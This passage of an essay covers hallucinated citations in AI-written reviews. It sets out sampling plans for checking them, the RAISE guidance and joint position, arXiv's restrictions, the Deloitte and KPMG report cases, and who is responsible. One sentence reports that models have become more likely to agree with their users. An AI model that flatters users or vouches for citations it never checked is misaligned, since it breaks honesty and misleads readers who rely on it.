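| 30 riskiest and 20 random others | 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes | about 10 |

These invented figures assume that the checker recognises every failure. If the author is bad at picking risky citations and the failures are spread evenly, the third plan still finds about five of them, as many as the random sample.

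Risk-based sampling makes the error rate harder to estimate. Suppose a reviewer checks all 30 high-risk items and finds nine failures, then checks a random 20 of the other 120 and finds one. Ten failures in 50 checks is 20%, but the one failure in the random sample represents about six among the 120, so the estimated overall rate is 15 out of 150, or 10%. Finding no failures in the random 20 would be only weak evidence that the other 120 were sound, because it would happen about a third of the time even if six of them were faulty.

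A citation is risky if an error in it would do harm or is likely. Errors can do harm when the citation supports a dose or a finding that the review's conclusion depends on. They are likely when the system read only an abstract, or when a paper discusses positions its authors reject. Authors should revise their list of risky kinds of citation as models change. The Stanford study that Губайловский describes found that nearly half of the weaknesses it examined had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. But models had become more likely to agree with their users, so an author should not rely on a chatbot's assurance that its citations are correct.

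### RAISE and the joint position

Guidance on AI in systematic reviews comes mainly from the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) initiative. People from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and an international group on review automation started it, and more than 30 other authors later joined, according to slides on the National Academies website. They began with an online survey that drew 164 responses. RAISE makes separate recommendations for each role, including reviewers, specialists in review methods, AI developers and publishers (Flemyng, 2025).

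In late 2025, four organisations that publish systematic reviews backed RAISE in a joint statement: Cochrane, Campbell, JBI (which works on evidence-based health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025) makes reviewers ultimately responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. Reviewers must also ensure that AI does not compromise the review's rigour or integrity, according to Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*.

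Reviewers should fully report any use of AI that "makes or suggests judgements". That would cover a tool that screens records or rates trials for bias, but presumably not a spelling checker. The statement also asks developers to follow RAISE, so that reviewers can judge a tool from public information.

The four organisations published the statement in their own journals, whose editors can reject a review that ignores it but have no such power over software companies. The title of JBI's *Global evidence leaders mandate responsible AI use* is stronger than the statement justifies, since the organisations say only that they "support the aims" of RAISE. Nobody appears to have measured whether the statement has made reviews more accurate, or whether more authors now report their use of AI.

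Authors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, cited by Akpinar and colleagues, people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed it. In Akpinar and colleagues' own study, participants who knew how each abstract had been written trusted the human-written abstracts and the edited ones more than participants who didn't know. Trust in abstracts written entirely by AI was almost the same in both groups (0.54 and 0.51 on a scale from −2 to 2). But the researchers supplied the labels, and readers may react differently when an author admits to using AI.

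The participants also disagreed about whether disclosure should be compulsory. The researchers sorted them into three groups by attitude. One group, 35% of the participants, tended to reject the idea that authors should always disclose AI use.

If authors disclose only that they used AI, readers can't tell what anyone checked. Authors who followed the sampling plan above could instead write, "An AI system drafted this review. We checked the 30 riskiest of its 150 citations against the full papers and corrected nine. We also checked a random 20 of the other 120 and corrected one." Readers could then estimate that about one in 20 of the 100 unchecked citations, or five, was still wrong.

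### Journals and conferences

Conference rules on AI writing vary. Among large AI conferences, AAAI prohibits "blind text generation", while NeurIPS allows authors to use LLMs for editing, according to Akpinar and colleagues. Other venues have no rule.

Journals and publishers mostly act after publication. Tay describes two cases covered by the news site Retraction Watch. Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article was retracted after 12 of its 14 references reportedly turned out not to exist. These cases are extreme, since most affected papers have only a few false references. In the *Lancet* audit, journals had taken no action on nearly all of the affected papers.

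### arXiv's restrictions

The preprint server arXiv introduced three restrictions in less than a year. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains. The Decoder reports that authors must supply proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

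arXiv adopted this rule because of a surge in reviews, many of them AI-generated, but did not publish figures to support it. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) estimated these figures with two detection methods and found that AI-generated text was more common in reviews than in other papers. But there are so many more papers of other kinds that the AI-generated ones outnumbered AI-generated reviews by almost six to one. The rule therefore misses most AI-generated papers, while the section on computers and society could lose half of its submissions. Peer review is also a weak filter, since Zhao and colleagues found that most hallucinated references survive it.

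In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) gives two examples of such evidence, hallucinated references and a leftover LLM instruction to fill in the real numbers. Once the ban ends, authors must get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it on arXiv.

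The terms of the ban have since become less clear. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases". It typically lifts the requirement after three peer-reviewed papers. Dietterich had announced the ban on X, and Tay points out that it did not appear on a formal arXiv page.

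arXiv uses a detection algorithm and reader complaints to find offending papers. Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, told Times Higher Education that the ban is welcome because science has many rules and few ways to enforce them. Abalkina sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills. But Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers with a small share of false references, so the ban could also catch many ordinary but careless authors.

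Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the ban widely. Zhao and colleagues' estimates imply thousands of offending manuscripts a year, and staff would have to rule on each one and deal with appeals. If 3,000 cases took an hour each, they would fill nearly two full-time jobs. Richardson argues that authors will have little reason to change if arXiv punishes only a few offenders. No count of the bans appears to be public, so their effect is unknown.

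The third restriction, in force from 1 October 2026, limits each author to two arXiv submissions a month, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026). In September, arXiv had received a record 40,363 papers, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Authors may still use AI as a tool. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

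arXiv received 42,000 papers in the first month of its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September, but the number might have risen faster without the cap. The cap may give moderators more time per paper, but it does little directly to prevent false references, because an author who submits one paper a year can still include them.

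SocArXiv, a separate server for the social sciences, turned away most new papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). This eased the pressure on moderators while SocArXiv wrote an AI policy, which it released in March 2026.

### Two consultancy reports

Governments and companies act on consultancy reports that usually haven't been peer reviewed. According to 張恭銘's *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary, Deloitte's Australian branch used GPT-4o on a report for the Australian government that contained invented legal and academic citations. In October 2025 the government published a corrected version that removed the false references and disclosed the use of AI but kept the same recommendations.

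The commentary puts Deloitte's refund at A$440,000, but that was the price of the whole contract, and Deloitte repaid only part of it. Automatic checkers often miss similar errors in AI-written papers, where a real number is attributed to the wrong thing.

Similar errors have embarrassed other governments. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents.

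The other report, by KPMG, was about AI agents. According to 張恭銘, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, checked the report's 45 citations and found that only five pointed correctly to their sources. The other 40 were misleading, partly fabricated or too vague to verify. KPMG took the report down. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) covered the case in June.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and the 40 citations that failed its check are not necessarily fabricated, because a citation too vague to verify may still refer to a real source. Still, anyone at KPMG who had tried to follow a handful of the citations would probably have noticed the problem. If 40 of 45 citations are bad, the chance that a random sample of five contains no bad ones is about one in a million.

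### The argument that the signer is responsible

Many of these rules rest on the idea that whoever signs a text is responsible for all of it. FlowingData (2026) quotes Dietterich as saying that this holds "irrespective of how the contents were generated". For a review, the argument could go as follows:

1. A citation tells the reader that a source exists and supports the sentence.
2. By signing a review, a person vouches for what it tells the reader.
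3. The signer could have checked any of the citations, or removed the ones they had no time to check.
4. The AI system cannot take over this responsibility, because it cannot publish a correction or face a penalty.
5. The signer is therefore responsible for every citation, including those the AI chose.

"Responsible" here means that the signer has to correct a false citation and explain how it got there, however carefully they checked. Whether they also deserve blame depends on how careful they were. An author who checked the 50 citations in the sampling plan and missed a subtle error elsewhere is much less to blame than one who opened none of the cited papers.

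The second premise is hardest to apply to papers with many authors. As a rule, arXiv holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. But if a paper from a team of thousands breaks the rules, arXiv will not suspend everyone. It will leave the team to find and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance, and may suspend that person too. This is sensible, but it means that not everyone named on a paper is answerable for every line. Large teams could avoid the ambiguity by naming who checked each section's citations.

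Dietterich also concludes that if authors clearly did not check an LLM's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". A false reference is good evidence that nobody checked that reference, but weaker evidence that the experiments are unreliable, since a different co-author may have run them carefully. A moderator with thousands of papers to handle may still reasonably decline to investigate further.

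### Objections and replies

The third premise seems too demanding when an AI system can write a review in minutes and a person needs 25 hours to check it. Detection software may not solve this problem. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that such tools take a lot of work to test and install, and soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt.

Researchers don't have to publish as fast as the software can write. An author with eight hours for checking can write a review with 50 citations instead of 150, or state how many of the 150 they checked. This is harder for a young researcher competing for jobs with people who check nothing. Individual responsibility therefore needs some enforcement, or careful authors will fall behind.

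Another objection is that vendors design the tools, decide what users can see, and advertise the results. If a tool reads only abstracts and doesn't disclose this, an author can't allow for it. Flemyng warns that commercial interests often drive AI development, and that the resulting tools are often opaque about their limitations and lack proper validation. Companies have also begun to advertise that they comply with the new guidance, as in Nested Knowledge's *Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis* (2025), subtitled "How Nested Knowledge Meets the New Standards". A company's own account of its compliance is weak evidence. The results of Cochrane's planned evaluation, which includes Nested Knowledge's tool, will be more informative.

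This objection shows that vendors are responsible too, but the signer still owes readers an explanation for errors. The vendor, in turn, should answer to the signer for what it hid or exaggerated. At a minimum, it should publish separate error rates for unsupported, broadened and overconfident claims, and mark every statement based only on an abstract. It should also give users a way to report errors, and tell earlier users when a confirmed error may have affected their reviews. The joint position only asks developers for transparency, but journals could in effect require it by refusing reviews made with tools that have no published evaluation.

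The argument also seems not to help an author whose work someone else's AI misrepresents. Elsevier's AI feature misreported a study by Madison Williams-Hoffman, who had not signed the summary or known about it. No one else had signed it either, so on a narrow reading nobody was responsible.

A publisher that prints an AI-generated summary beside a paper should answer for that summary, because it chose to publish the text under its own name and could have checked it or left it out. An "AI-generated" label warns readers but does not correct mistakes. The publisher should also show the summary to the paper's author before readers see it, since the author is the person most likely to spot a mistake.

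Once a summary is online, the author needs a named contact and a deadline for a reply. While the publisher investigates, it should hide the disputed sentence, because a missing summary harms the author less than a false one. It should also leave a dated note of what it changed for anyone who has already relied on the error. For new papers, checking the summary would take little extra work, because the publisher could send it with the proofs that authors already approve.
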